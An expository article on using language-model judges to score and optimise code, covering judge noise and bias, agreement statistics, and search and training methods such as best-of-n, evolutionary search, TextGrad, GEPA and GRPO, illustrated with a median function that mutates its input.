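# Language model judges as objective functions for code

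## What does it mean to use a model's judgement as an objective?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read computer code as well as write it. Software researchers have begun to use them as judges. A person gives the model a program and a plain-language description of what the program should do, and the model replies with a verdict or a mark. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of this practice in software engineering, 26 of them from the first eight months of 2025. Model judges are attractive mainly because experienced reviewers are slow and expensive, and tests need someone to write them and a working environment to run in.

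A model's judgement becomes an objective when a computer generates many versions of a program, has the model score each one, and keeps the version with the highest score. The model then serves as an objective function, a rule that gives each candidate a number that the search tries to raise. Engineers have long used objective functions that a machine can calculate exactly, such as running time. A model's score instead depends on how it reads the program's text, and that reading can be wrong.

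### A function that passes its tests

Suppose the goal is "return the median of a list without changing the list", and a candidate program in the language Python looks like this:

```python
def median(values):
    values.sort()
    n = len(values)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return values[n // 2]
    return (values[n // 2 - 1] + values[n // 2]) / 2
```

The function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. Both answers are right, so tests that check only returned values will pass. But the function does not meet the goal, because the line `values.sort()` reorders the caller's list. If that list held a week of temperatures in date order, they would now run from coldest to warmest and the dates would be lost. Changing the line to `values = sorted(values)`, which sorts a copy, would fix this.

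A test could catch the fault by comparing the list before and after the call, but someone would have to think of writing that test. A judge may catch the fault without one because its input includes both the faulty line and the clause that line violates.

### The objective, written out

Call the program x; more generally x is an artefact, the thing under assessment, which could also be a patch or a set of tests. Call the goal g and the judge's score S(x, g). The search problem is to find

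x* = arg max S(x, g), over all programs x that the search can reach.

The program x* has the highest score for the goal g. Much of machine learning minimizes a loss instead, which we can define here as L(x, g) = −S(x, g). Programs that score 3, 7 and 9 then have losses of −3, −7 and −9, so the program with the highest score has the lowest loss.

This way of stating the problem predates judges for code. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) treated an instruction to a language model as a kind of program and searched for the instruction with the highest score. That score depended on questions with known answers. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote the same arg max without relying on known answers. Their objective was how well an artefact satisfies a user's request, which nobody can compute directly,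 so they used a judge (GPT-4o) in place of a formula.

Their version adds a rendering step between the candidate and the judge. If a program draws a chart, the judge sees the chart and not the code. The score can reflect only what the judge sees, so a judge that saw only the outputs 2 and 2.5 could not detect the reordered list.

The score itself comes from an ordinary request to a model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, write the call as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the programming task, r the response under assessment, q the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ the joining of these texts into one prompt. For the median function the prompt might be:

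```
Task: Return the median of a list without changing the list.
Candidate: (the source code of the function)
Instruction: Explain whether the candidate does what the task asks.
Finish with a line that reads "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 10.
```

The judge replies in text, for example a paragraph about sorting followed by "Score: 4". A few lines of conventional code then find "Score:", read the digits after it and return 4. S does not use the rest of the reply, though a search can use the judge's comments in other ways.

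A judge model sometimes fails to give a verdict that can be extracted from its output. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked small open models to choose between two pieces of code and end with a verdict in a fixed format. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B complied about 99% of the time. Qwen3-4B complied in only 44% of cases, and in many of the others it kept writing until it reached its output limit. Anyone who uses such a judge as an objective has to decide, as part of that objective, whether a missing verdict leads to another attempt, the lowest score, or removal of the candidate.

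### Why no gradient reaches the program

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each adjustable number in the network changed slightly. A program can't be improved in the same way because several steps between the code and its score have no usable gradient.

Code is discrete text. There is no program a hundredth of the way from `values.sort()` to `sorted(values)`, so one cannot take a small step between them and measure its effect. Changing a single character usually produces either a different program or one that will not run.

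The verdict breaks the chain of derivatives again. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software around it then draws one. The drawn tokens form a string, which is converted to a number. An infinitesimal change in the probabilities nearly always leaves the string the same and occasionally changes it to a different one, and neither case gives a useful slope.

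The remaining obstacle is that companies selling access to their models return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no derivatives. Zhou and colleagues already gave this limitation as a reason for searching over text directly.

Some judges have an extra layer that outputs a score directly, without sampling text. Anyone with the weights of such a judge can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the numbers that represent the input inside the model. But following the gradient leads to lists of numbers that match no actual code. The remaining option is to propose whole programs, score them and propose again. This is black-box optimisation, and several families of search method do it.

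### The score is a random draw

Because the software samples the reply, the same prompt can produce "Score: 4" on one call and "Score: 6" on the next, so S(x, g) is strictly one draw from a distribution. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, includes this randomness in the definition of a judge. To measure the spread, Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, about 14% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The median question had a rate of only 4% to 6%, but eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each judge. The test was deliberately hard, with two good answers to every question. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the instability may come from order and not from sampling.

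Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard gave judges of code each case twice under identical settings. A GPT model whose version they do not name repeated its verdict in 85% of code-generation cases, 93% of code-repair cases and 70% of cases about unit tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did so in 59%, 66% and 50%, where choosing between the two possible verdicts at random would give about 50%.

Much of this randomness comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how freely the model departs from the most probable token. At zero, it always takes the most probable one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark student essays, traced between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance to the study's chosen temperature of 0.7. Yagubyan still found some inconsistency at a temperature of zero, probably because of details of how the provider runs the model.

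The other remedy is to ask several times and average. A simple model shows how far that goes. Write the i-th score as

Sᵢ(x, g) = Q(x, g) + b(x, g) + eᵢ,

where Q is the true quality on the judge's scale, b is an error that the judge makes every time it reads this program, and eᵢ is noise that averages to zero. If the draws are independent, the mean of k of them has noise smaller by a factor of √k. The term b stays exactly where it was. If a judge regularly overlooks the in-place sort, a hundred readings will yield a very precise overestimate. The essay audit found this pattern in practice: the judges repeated themselves well, yet on only one of four essay sets did the best of them have a smaller error than the typical gap between two trained human markers. Its summary is that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

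### Score, test result and intended quality

Q in that equation stands for intended quality, or how well the artefact matches what the person wanted. Nobody observes it directly. The judge's score and the test suite's result are both estimates of it, and they are easy to confuse. For the median function, the tests pass but the intended quality is poor, and the judge's score could be high or low.

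The gap between tests and intentions is large in real software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that takes real problems from open-source projects and grades solutions with tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the patch did not fix the problem or broke something else. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which are no longer current, and the models had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

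Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tasks had tests that rejected working code over details the task never mentioned, and others had tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes.

Human opinion is also an imperfect measure of intended quality. When METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

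Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its judgements with reference labels, which are either test results or human ratings. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, label a program good if it passes every unit test and bad if it fails any. If the tests check only returned values, the median function counts as good under this rule, and a judge that rejects it for reordering the list counts as mistaken.

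### Marks, comparisons and rubrics

The prompt above asks for pointwise judging, in which the model scores one artefact at a time. This gives S directly, but the scale can be too coarse to guide a search, because tied scores provide no direction. Jiang and colleagues had ten open models score pairs of programs from 1 to 5, with one correct and one incorrect program in each pair. The two programs received the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the judge.

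In pairwise judging, the model compares two artefacts and picks the better one. This avoids ties if the prompt forbids them, but it gives a preference, not a score. One way to get a score is to count wins, so that a program that beats seven of nine rivals scores 7/9. That score depends on the rivals, so it can change when the pool does. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten candidates make 45 pairs. A forced choice doesn't show that the two artefacts differed much in quality. Yagubyan's judges picked winners between answers whose average marks differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten when the same judges scored them separately.

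Either form of judging can use a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for the median function might require that the program return the middle value of an odd-length list, average the two middle values of an even-length list, and leave the caller's list unchanged. Zhao, Yang and colleagues have a model break the request into yes-or-no requirements like these, and their score is the fraction that the judge marks as satisfied. A judge that read the function above correctly would give it 2/3.

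The verdict on each line of the rubric in that figure is easier to check than one overall impression. But weighting the lines equally is a choice, and here it gives a program that damages its input the same score as one that mishandles even-length lists. The rubric also omits the empty list, on which this function crashes, so a search guided by it isn't rewarded for fixing the crash.

### Counting a judge's errors

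When the verdict is either pass or fail, a table with four cells describes a judge's record. The counts here are invented and cover 200 programs whose true status is known.

| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program meets the goal | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Program does not meet the goal | 24 | 56 | 80 |

The judge failed 12 of the 120 correct programs, a false rejection rate of 10%. It passed 24 of the 80 incorrect programs, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Overall, it judged 164 of the 200 programs correctly, or 82%.

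If the task is harder and only 20 of the 200 programs are right, a judge with the same error rates passes 18 of those and 54 of the 180 wrong ones. Three in four of the programs it accepts are now wrong, compared with fewer than one in five before. Accepting wrong programs is the more worrying error for a search, because the search keeps what the judge accepts, and most candidates on a hard problem are wrong. The judge also passes 36% of the programs overall, when only 10% are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the same pair of error rates and shows that such a judge overestimates weak systems and underestimates strong ones, and that one can correct this error if both rates are known.

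Raw agreement has a further weakness, which is that some of it comes free. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each says pass:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, chance agreement is 53%, so 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.62. Yagubyan's two judges agreed with each other on 76% of questions, but their kappa was only 0.51.

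However, kappa changes with the mix of right and wrong programs. It drops to 0.28 for the harder task, although the judge's two error rates are the same. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to kappa for this reason and prefer the average of the share of right programs passed and the share of wrong programs failed. That average is 80% in both invented cases. They add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. For code it often isn't known, as the audits of test suites show, and kappa then at least measures agreement between two fallible raters without assuming that either is correct.

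Correlation is a suitable measure of agreement for graded marks. It measures whether the programs that people rate higher also tend to get higher marks from the judge, and it ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Correlation ignores a constant shift: if reviewers give three programs 2, 5 and 8 and the judge gives them 4, 7 and 10, the correlation is 1. The shift doesn't affect a search that only ranks candidates, but a search that stops at the first program to score 7 could accept one that reviewers gave a 5. A judge can also achieve a high correlation mostly by separating very bad programs from decent ones, even if its ordering of the best few, which a search has to choose between, is close to random.

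## How is code improved when the score has no gradient?

All the methods in use replace the missing gradient with a loop. A language model called the generator writes programs, the judge assesses them, and a rule decides which programs survive or what input the generator gets next. The judge must supply a ranking, a number or an explanation of what is wrong, depending on the method. The number of judge calls ranges from a handful for one function to tens of thousands for a training run.

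### Best-of-n selection

The simplest method is to generate n programs and keep the one with the highest score.

```
candidates = n programs from generate(g)
return the candidate x with the highest S(x, g)
```

To pick the best of n candidate programs, the judge only needs to rank them, because the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the choice. Pointwise judging, which scores each program separately, takes n calls. Pairwise judging can run as a knockout tournament with n − 1 comparisons, so ten candidates need nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. However, one wrong verdict in a knockout can eliminate the best program.

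Zhou and colleagues' 2022 search for instructions, which they called automatic prompt engineering, selected from a model's proposals in this way.

Best-of-n can't return a program better than the best one sampled. If the generator gets a task right one time in ten, ten samples contain at least one right program about 65% of the time, and the judge still has to pick it out. The samples are also independent, so a fault the judge detected in the first program can turn up again in the tenth.

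### Keep a change only if it scores higher

A search can instead start from one program and change it repeatedly.

```
x = generate(g)
s = S(x, g)
repeat T times:
    y = propose_change(x, g)
    t = S(y, g)
    if t > s:
        x = y
        s = t
return x
```

This takes T + 1 judge calls for T proposals. The judge returns a number or, in pairwise form, a verdict on whether y beats x.

Storing the score s saves calls, but one unusually high score can then block the search. Suppose a program whose scores average 6 receives an 8. A better program that averages 7 will then usually score below 8 and be rejected. Scoring the current program again in every round avoids this but takes 2T calls. The search can also get stuck at a program that no small change improves, even though a complete rewrite would score higher.

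In the pseudocode, the model that proposes a change is given only the current program. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a method from 2023, also gives the model earlier results. *GAAPO*, a later study of prompt optimisation, describes OPRO as keeping a record of the best prompts so far, ranked by performance, and using it to generate new ones. The record is meant to help the model identify what the high-scoring prompts have in common.

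### Populations and trees

Keeping several programs at once makes it less likely that the search gets stuck.

```
pool = m programs from generate(g), each with its score
repeat for T generations:
    parents = a sample from pool that favours high scores
    children = k programs from generate(g, parents)
    score the children and add them to pool
    discard low scorers, but keep some variety
return the highest scorer in pool
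```

A search with an initial pool of m candidates and k children in each of T generations needs m + kT judge calls. With a pool of 20 and 20 children in each of 50 generations, that is 1,020 calls. The judge's scores must remain comparable from one generation to the next.

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a prominent system of this type. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that in each generation, AlphaEvolve passes some of the better-scoring programs to a language model, which writes new variants. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only correct, top-ranked programs then enter the database, and names two techniques for keeping variety. An island model runs several pools of programs separately, so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits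 such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can stay even if a longer one scores higher.

AlphaEvolve's scores come from a function that the user writes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) points out that this function can return any set of metrics and that AlphaEvolve cannot modify it. In the mathematical work, a program calculates the scores. But a user's function could also call a language model judge and return, for example, a readability score alongside a measured running time. The judge's score would then be an optional addition, and calculated metrics would still be used to determine whether the program works.

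Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends starting with checks that need little compute, so that a program with a syntax error or a security violation never reaches the tests that need a lot. Running these checks before the judge also reduces the number of judge calls. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* warns that a run's score can rise a little at a time by chance, without real progress. A noisy judge makes this more likely, because each new candidate is another chance for a score that is too high by luck.

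Tree search instead organises the candidates as a tree, where each branch is one decision about how to write the program and each path from root to leaf gives a complete program.

```
repeat N times:
    follow the most promising branches down from the root
    add a new decision and write the complete program x
    r = S(x, g)
    add r to the record of every decision on the path
```

A common rule for "most promising" is UCT, which gives each branch the value

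UCT = average score + c √(ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch).

The last term rewards branches that the search has rarely tried. With c = √3 and a parent with ten visits, a branch with eight visits and an average score of 7 has a UCT value of 7.9. A branch with two visits and an average of 6.5 has a value of 8.4, so the search tries it next. Here the judge must give numerical scores on a stable scale, because the rule averages them and adds a term of fixed size.

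### A reward from −1 to 10

*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (Yu, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of tree search to write programs for planning problems stated in words. In one example, the program must find the lowest total transmission power that still gives two phone users a good enough signal. Each branch is an instruction for encoding one part of the problem. The system runs the finished program and gives a second model the problem description and the execution trace (everything the program printed, including errors), but not the source code. The second model returns a reward from −1 to 10, an explanation and three yes-or-no verdicts.

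The rubric fixes the reward only for a program that fails to run, which gets −1. For any other program, the judge starts from "a base score" and raises it for complete output, satisfied constraints, a good objective value and, where a reference answer exists, closeness to it. The rubric doesn't specify the base score or how much each criterion is worth, so a program that violates a constraint could get a 2 or an 8. In the prompt's sample reply, a program with a violated constraint and a wrong answer scores 7.5.

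To see how much this looseness matters, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 30 fixed traces five times each. The 15 traces with optimal answers got 10 every time. For the other 15, the highest and lowest marks for the same trace differed by 1.38 points on average, and by 6.2 in one case. Four of those 15 received a 10 in all five gradings although a numerical comparison showed their answers were wrong, so averaging more gradings would not correct their scores.

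The search helped more on some sets of problems than on others. With GPT-5, a variant that uses less compute by reusing plans across problems reached the reference answer on 92% of one set, against 73% for a single attempt. On another set, it reached 78%, against 76% for a single attempt. In a further test with three tries per problem, full tree search found at least one right answer for 82% of problems, against 78% for independent sampling, but used almost five times as many tokens. The judge had the reference answers during the search, so the method may do worse on problems nobody has solved.

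Each pass through the tree can involve three judge calls on the planned steps, one on the finished program and two after repairs, so three passes can require up to 18 calls.

### Revision guided by criticism

The methods above need only a score. A judge that flags `values.sort()` as a fault can also output the reason, and a model can use that reason to choose what to change.

```
x = generate(g)
repeat T times:
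    c = criticise(x, g)
    x = revise(x, c, g)
return x
```

A judge can guide revisions with written criticism, without giving a score. T rounds of revision require T judge calls and T calls to the model that revises the code. Self-Refine (2023) is an early example, in which one model criticises and revises its own answer. The basic loop doesn't check whether a revision is an improvement, so a bad revision replaces a good program. Asking the judge for a score along with its criticism adds that check, with one extra judge call to score the final version.

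ProTeGi, another method from 2023, applied criticism to prompts under the name "textual gradient". *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* gives the example of a prompt for sorting messages into positive, negative and neutral, which leads a model to label the sarcastic "Oh great, another Monday!" as neutral. ProTeGi has a model describe the flaw in the prompt, then uses that description to revise the prompt.

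### What TextGrad's gradient is

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from prompts to code, molecules and other things that can be written as text. Its software is modelled on PyTorch, a standard tool for training neural networks. Users write `loss.backward()` and `optimizer.step()` as they would in PyTorch, but both commands send text to a language model instead of computing real derivatives.

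The loss for a piece of code is a prompt that contains the code and its goal and asks for an evaluation. The model's reply, L, is a piece of text. To find the "gradient" with respect to some variable x, TextGrad makes another request. In simplified form, where y is the output that came from x,

∂L/∂x = LLM(x, y, criticism of y, "Explain how to improve x").

The update is a further request:

x_new = LLM(x, ∂L/∂x, "Incorporate the criticisms, and produce a new variable").

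For the median function, ∂L/∂x might be the sentence "The call to `values.sort()` reorders the caller's list, so sort a copy instead." The update step would then return the function with that line changed.

TextGrad can also pass criticism back through several steps. Suppose a prompt produces a program and a judge evaluates the program. TextGrad first uses a model to suggest how the program should change, then gives a model those suggestions and the prompt to generate suggestions for changing the prompt. This imitates the chain rule, which multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. If a variable feeds into several later steps, TextGrad collects the criticisms from all of them, whereas calculus would add the derivatives.

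None of these replies is a derivative, which is the limit of the ratio of a change in the loss to a change in x as the change in x shrinks towards zero. TextGrad's loss is text, so there is no numerical change to divide, and code can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A small enough step against a nonzero gradient is also guaranteed to lower the loss, whereas a criticism can be mistaken, the rewrite can break something else, and a second request can produce different advice. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients "a metaphor for textual feedback from LLMs". The metaphor fits in one respect, because a criticism, like a gradient, indicates what to change and in which direction.

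Each round on a single program takes up to three model calls, for the evaluation, the criticism and the rewrite. A chain with more steps needs up to one extra call per step.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to solve difficult problems from LeetCode, a website for practising job-interview questions, and checked each solution with the site's hidden tests. TextGrad solved 36% of the problems after five rounds. Reflexion, an earlier method based on self-criticism, solved 31%, and a single attempt solved 23% or 26% (the paper gives both figures). The judge's prompt included results from a few visible tests, so the experiment doesn't show what a judge can do by only reading the code. The single attempt also had fewer chances to succeed than the five-round methods.

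### Combining scores with criticism

Later methods use criticism to propose a change and a score to decide whether to keep it. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this mainly for prompts. Its evaluator returns a score and text, such as compiler errors or the rubric lines that failed. A model reads this text and proposes a new prompt, which GEPA keeps if the score improves on a small batch of tasks.

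GEPA's rule for choosing what to change next is unusual. It favours candidates that hold the top score on at least one task. Suppose three prompts have these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Prompt C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

GEPA picks A as the next parent two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time. It never picks C, although C has the highest average and would be the final answer if the search stopped here. The aim is to preserve what A and B each do right until a later prompt combines them. For a single program scored against a rubric, the rubric's lines could serve as the tasks.

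GEPA uses more evaluations than scoring one artefact per round. With batches of three tasks and a selection set of 50, it runs six evaluations for each proposal and another 50 for each proposal that passes.

Feedback Descent, by Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), replaces a numeric score with a comparison. The judge compares a new candidate with the current best, picks a winner and explains how to improve. The new candidate becomes the current best only if it wins, but the explanation goes into a record either way. The model reads the whole record before its next attempt, so it can avoid repeating a rejected idea.

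Lee and colleagues tested this on SVG code, which describes pictures as text. GPT-5-mini compared the rendered pictures in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. After five rounds, the results beat directly prompted pictures in 80% to 100% of comparisons for nearly every combination of subject and style, with a low of 50%, even when the direct prompt included the judge's criteria. Because the judge's preferences defined success, the experiment shows that the loop raises S, but not whether people would prefer the pictures.

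A separate experiment on drug-like molecules measured how much the explanations themselves helped. The main part of the score came from a docking simulator, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. With full explanations, the search averaged 9.91 across six proteins. When the model learned only whether its latest molecule had won, the average was 8.17, barely above the 8.13 from independent sampling. Explanations shuffled between molecules gave 7.81, which suggests that irrelevant criticism is worse than none. But the explanations drew on chemistry software and databases, so they gave the model proposing changes facts it did not have, which a judge that only reads the source code cannot do.

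### Withholding the score

In *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (July 2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues question whether a model needs a program's score to propose edits. They argue that a single score is a poor guide to which part of a complex program to change, because the same score can have many explanations. Their method, HERO, gives the model only the task and the current program and asks for several small edits that don't overlap. It then tries different subsets of the edits and keeps the one that scores highest.

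If three edits would change the score by +3, +2 and −6, applying all three lowers it by 1. An all-or-nothing rule therefore rejects them all and loses two good edits. Testing subsets shows that the two good edits alone raise the score by 5. But the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of edits. Five edits have 31 non-empty subsets, and HERO tests only a selection when there are too many.

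Fu and colleagues compared HERO with rival methods for evolving programs that play the board game Othello, using Qwen-Plus as the generator. Against an easy opponent, HERO's program won 97% of games, and the two closest rivals won 90% and 93%. Against a hard opponent, it won 85%, and no rival exceeded 15%. Each method had 60 steps, but one HERO step can include many more evaluations than a rival's. Without recombining edits, HERO still won 44% of games against the hard opponent, so recombination explains only part of its advantage.

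These scores came from games, so it's unclear how well HERO would work with a judge. Fu and colleagues found that a rough estimate from a few games was enough to rank the subsets. Random noise in a judge's scores might do equally little harm, but an error the judge repeats on every reading would not average out the way luck does over several games.

The results of HERO and Feedback Descent are compatible, although the two papers seem to give opposite advice about feedback. In Feedback Descent's molecule experiment, being told only which candidate won helped very little, and HERO leaves scores out of its prompts. Both results suggest using the judge's score to select programs and its explanation, if specific and correct, to propose changes.

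### Training the generator with the score

All the methods so far leave the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make it more likely to write programs that score well.

```
repeat for each training step:
    for each goal g in a batch:
        programs = k programs from generate(g)
        scores = S(x, g) for each program x
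        advantage of x = (score of x − mean score) / standard deviation
    adjust the weights to make programs with positive advantage
        more likely and programs with negative advantage less likely
```

A real gradient appears here, though it is a gradient with respect to the weights. Let p(x | g) be the probability that a generator with weights θ writes program x for goal g. The gradient of its average score is

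∇θ E[S(x, g)] = E[S(x, g) ∇θ log p(x | g)].

The derivative on the right applies only to the generator's own probability, which is a smooth function of its weights. S multiplies that derivative, so the judge can return a score without a gradient.

The advantage in the pseudocode comes from a widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). If four programs score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all four score 6, their advantages are all 0 and the group has no effect on the weights. The frequent ties that Jiang and colleagues found in pointwise marks would therefore waste some of the training compute.

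Scoring a program takes one judge call, and training requires scoring many programs. Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO with 24,000 rollouts, each a complete attempt and its evaluation. Scoring these with a judge would take 24,000 calls, or 120,000 if each score were an average of five. On the open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA scored 6% higher than GRPO on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The tasks included mathematics and question answering, but no programming. Training may still be worthwhile if the same generator will be used for many goals, because a search has to start again for each one.

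Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* uses a cake analogy to explain why learning from a score alone is inefficient. If a taster likes the chocolate but wants more cherries, and writes down only "4/5", the baker has to bake many more cakes to discover what was missing.

### A deployed loop: Anthropic's Outcomes

Criticism and revision are now part of commercial products. One example is Outcomes, a feature of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running AI agents. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes the procedure. The user writes a description of the result and a required rubric. An agent does the work, and a separate grader checks it against each criterion. The grader has its own context window, so it doesn't see the conversation in which the agent planned and did the work. If the work fails a criterion, the grader's explanation goes back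 to the agent for another attempt. The loop runs for at most three iterations by default, and the user can raise the limit to 20.

The grader is usually the same model as the agent. In Anthropic's guide to the feature, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) say that each check starts a new grader with the agent's model and tools. The fresh context may or may not remove the model's preference for its own output. Tools matter for code because a grader that can run a program doesn't have to rely on reading it.

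Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything by default, and they advise writing criteria that force the grader to produce evidence. For the median function, a grader can easily approve "does not change its input" without checking, so a better criterion is "Call the function on a list containing 3, 1, 2 and confirm that the list is still 3, 1, 2 afterwards." In their worked example, an agent wrote a business brief about electric car charging stations. The grader rejected the first version because it lacked a figure and cited a news article instead of an official filing. It rejected the second because the new source was a press release, and it accepted the third. The run took about 13 minutes.

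Unlike the searches above, Outcomes stops at the first version that meets every criterion instead of looking for the highest possible score. A lenient rubric therefore ends the loop early with a weak result.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) reports that agents using Outcomes had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It doesn't identify the tasks. On internal benchmarks for generating files, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. The announcement gives no figure for code, so these gains provide little evidence of how well the loop improves programs.

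Developers can build a similar goal mode for other agents with Open Agent Loops, a programming library that runs an agent in rounds until a grader returns "done" or the loop reaches a limit. The grader can be ordinary code, and the library's tutorial combines a strict code check with a fast model's judgement. Feedback from a failed check becomes the next prompt.

### Two rounds on the median function

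The following run uses the pointwise prompt from 1 to 10 and keeps a revision only if its score rises. The judge's replies are invented. The search starts with the function that calls `values.sort()`, and the judge replies:

```
The results are correct for odd and even lengths, but values.sort()
reorders the caller's list, which the task forbids. Sort a copy.
Score: 4
```

The generator receives the goal, the function and this comment. It changes one line:

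```python
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    n = len(values)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return values[n // 2]
    return (values[n // 2 - 1] + values[n // 2]) / 2
```

The judge reads the new version and replies:

```
The caller's list now stays as it was. An empty list still causes an
IndexError, which does not tell the caller what went wrong.
Score: 8
```

Since 8 is higher than 4, the search keeps the revision and passes the new comment to the generator, which adds a check:

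```python
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    n = len(values)
    if n == 0:
        raise ValueError("an empty list has no median")
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return values[n // 2]
    return (values[n // 2 - 1] + values[n // 2]) / 2
```

The judge gives this version a 9, so the search keeps it too. The two rounds took three judge calls and two revisions. Best-of-n would have needed a sample that happened to avoid both faults.

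With the three-line rubric from the earlier example, the loop would have stopped after the first revision, because that version returns the right value for odd and even lists and leaves the input alone. The second revision handles empty lists, a requirement that appears in the judge's comment but not in the goal. The generator could also have met this requirement by returning 0, which prevents the crash and might have earned the same 9. But then a caller couldn't tell a week with no temperature readings from a week with a median of zero degrees.

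## How often does the judge agree with tests?

A search like the one on the median function helps only if the judge's verdicts are mostly right. Researchers check this by withholding the test results from the judge and counting how often its verdicts match them. Tests are imperfect. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-ABS* that one in five patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests was wrong. But tests give the same result no matter who runs them.

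Agreement varies widely with the judge and the task. The best judge in a large 2025 comparison picked the correct program from a pair about 80% of the time. In a September 2026 study of patches to real software, three judges approved between 40% and 66% of the incorrect patches.

### Choosing between a right program and a wrong one

For CodeJudgeBench, the 2025 comparison, Jiang and colleagues had strong models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet repeatedly answer 1,055 problems from programming competitions, then used tests to sort the answers. Each of the benchmark's 5,352 items pairs an answer that passed with one that failed. The answers are solutions to a problem in 2,103 pairs, repairs to a faulty program in 2,409, and test cases in the other 840. Each test case gives an input and its expected output, and the judge has to pick the test case whose output is correct.

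The prompt for general-purpose judges asks them to write their own solution first and then choose, with no ties allowed. Every judge sees each pair in both orders, and its score is the average, so guessing gives 50%. These are nine of the 26 judges:

| Judge | Extended reasoning | Solutions | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | yes | 82% | 85% | 79% | 82% |
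| Claude-4-Sonnet | yes | 79% | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 77% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Claude-4-Opus | yes | 76% | 81% | 72% | 76% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | yes | 66% | 71% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71% | 72% | 54% | 66% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | no | 58% | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| Prometheus-14B | no | 59% | 63% | 49% | 57% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | no | 54% | 46% | 59% | 53% |

A model with extended reasoning writes a long analysis, often correcting itself, before it answers. Each of the 17 judges that do this averaged above 62%, and each of the nine that don't averaged below 60%. Size mattered much less. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat judges almost nine times as large, including some trained specifically for judging.

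Jiang and colleagues also divide the pairs into easy, medium and hard. They count a pair as hard if few of the strongest judges got it right, so low scores on hard pairs are partly a result of the definition. Suppose five judges toss coins, and we call a pair hard if at most two of them pick the right program. The five will average 31% on the hard pairs, although no pair is harder than any other. On the hard solution pairs, Gemini-2.5-Pro got 62% right and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got only 37%, well below guessing. The same selection inflates the scores on easy pairs, which are near 99%.

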